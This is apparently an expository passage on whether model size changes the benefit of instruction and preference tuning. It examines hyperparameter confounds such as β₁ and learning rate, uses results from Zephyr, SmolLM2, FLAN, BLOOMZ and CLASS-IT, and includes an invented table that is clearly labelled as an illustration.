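The measured gain for Zephyr-7B depended heavily on β₁. Before preference training, the model had a win rate of 15.1% on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of answers to instructions. After training, the rate was 23.4% with β₁ at 0.1, 15.2% with 0.008, and 11.7% with 1. A team that had chosen its settings on the small SmolLM2 would have used a value below 0.008 and might have concluded that the method doesn't work on larger models.

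With settings chosen for their small size, all three SmolLM2 models trained with the new method beat their starting versions in over 90% of comparisons. However, the team used the same measure to pick the best stage of training, and did not report whether the models lost other abilities. Viano and colleagues suggest that model size affects how far to trust the ratings, but Zephyr and SmolLM2 also differ in their pretraining.

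The learning rate could create a false size effect in the same way. Suppose a small and a large model have these invented gains, in points, at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −1 | +6 |
| 0.00003 | +5 | +3 |
| 0.0001 | +2 | −4 |

A team that used the lowest rate for both models would report that tuning hurts small models and helps large ones, as Google did. A team that used the highest rate would report the reverse. When each model is trained at its own best rate, the gains are 5 and 6 points, so size makes little difference.

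A learning rate that suits a large model can be too low or too high for a small one. Developers often pretrain small models at higher rates, as Bethune and colleagues did, so a large model's rate may be too low for a small one to learn to follow new instructions. But if the small model has had much more pretraining per parameter, the same rate may be too high and cause more forgetting.

Several of the main experiments are open to this objection. Google used the same settings for every FLAN model, and Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every BLOOMZ model. OpenAI's experiment could be biased in the opposite direction, because it searched the narrowest range of settings for the largest model. Searching the same wide range at every size would show how much of each pattern comes from the settings, but none of these teams reported doing so.

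### A test at 100 million parameters

If small models are easy to damage, the damage should be most visible in very small ones. The *CLASS-IT* experiments used models with 100 million and 140 million parameters, pretrained on about 728 million words and instruction-tuned on another 180 million. The tuning was about 25% as long as the pretraining, compared with about 0.2% for FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model. *CLASS-IT*'s tuning data came from telephone conversations and questions and answers about Simple Wikipedia articles.

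The zero-shot tests compared the probabilities that a model gives to words or sentences, such as whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. They measured what the model had kept from pretraining and did not require it to follow an instruction. Tuning did not reliably improve scores on these tests, but it did not cause an obvious collapse.

The overlap between the pretraining and tuning data may have protected these models. The conversations and Wikipedia articles used for tuning were also in the pretraining text, so tuning repeated some of what the models had already learned, much as mixing pretraining text into the tuning data does. Tuning on unfamiliar material might have done more harm.

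The researchers also fine-tuned untuned and instruction-tuned models on several language-understanding tasks, using up to 10,000 examples of each. On every task, at least one instruction-tuned version beat the untuned model. This is weaker evidence of a benefit than it sounds, because there were five instruction-tuned versions, trained on different selections and orders of the data. If instruction tuning had no effect, the best of the five would still beat the untuned model about five times in six.

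More convincingly, the two 140-million-parameter versions tuned on the two datasets in sequence were the only models to score above average on every task. The differences were still small, and no version was consistently the best. Both sizes used the same learning rate for instruction tuning, a tenth of the initial pretraining rate, so better settings might have produced a clearer gain.
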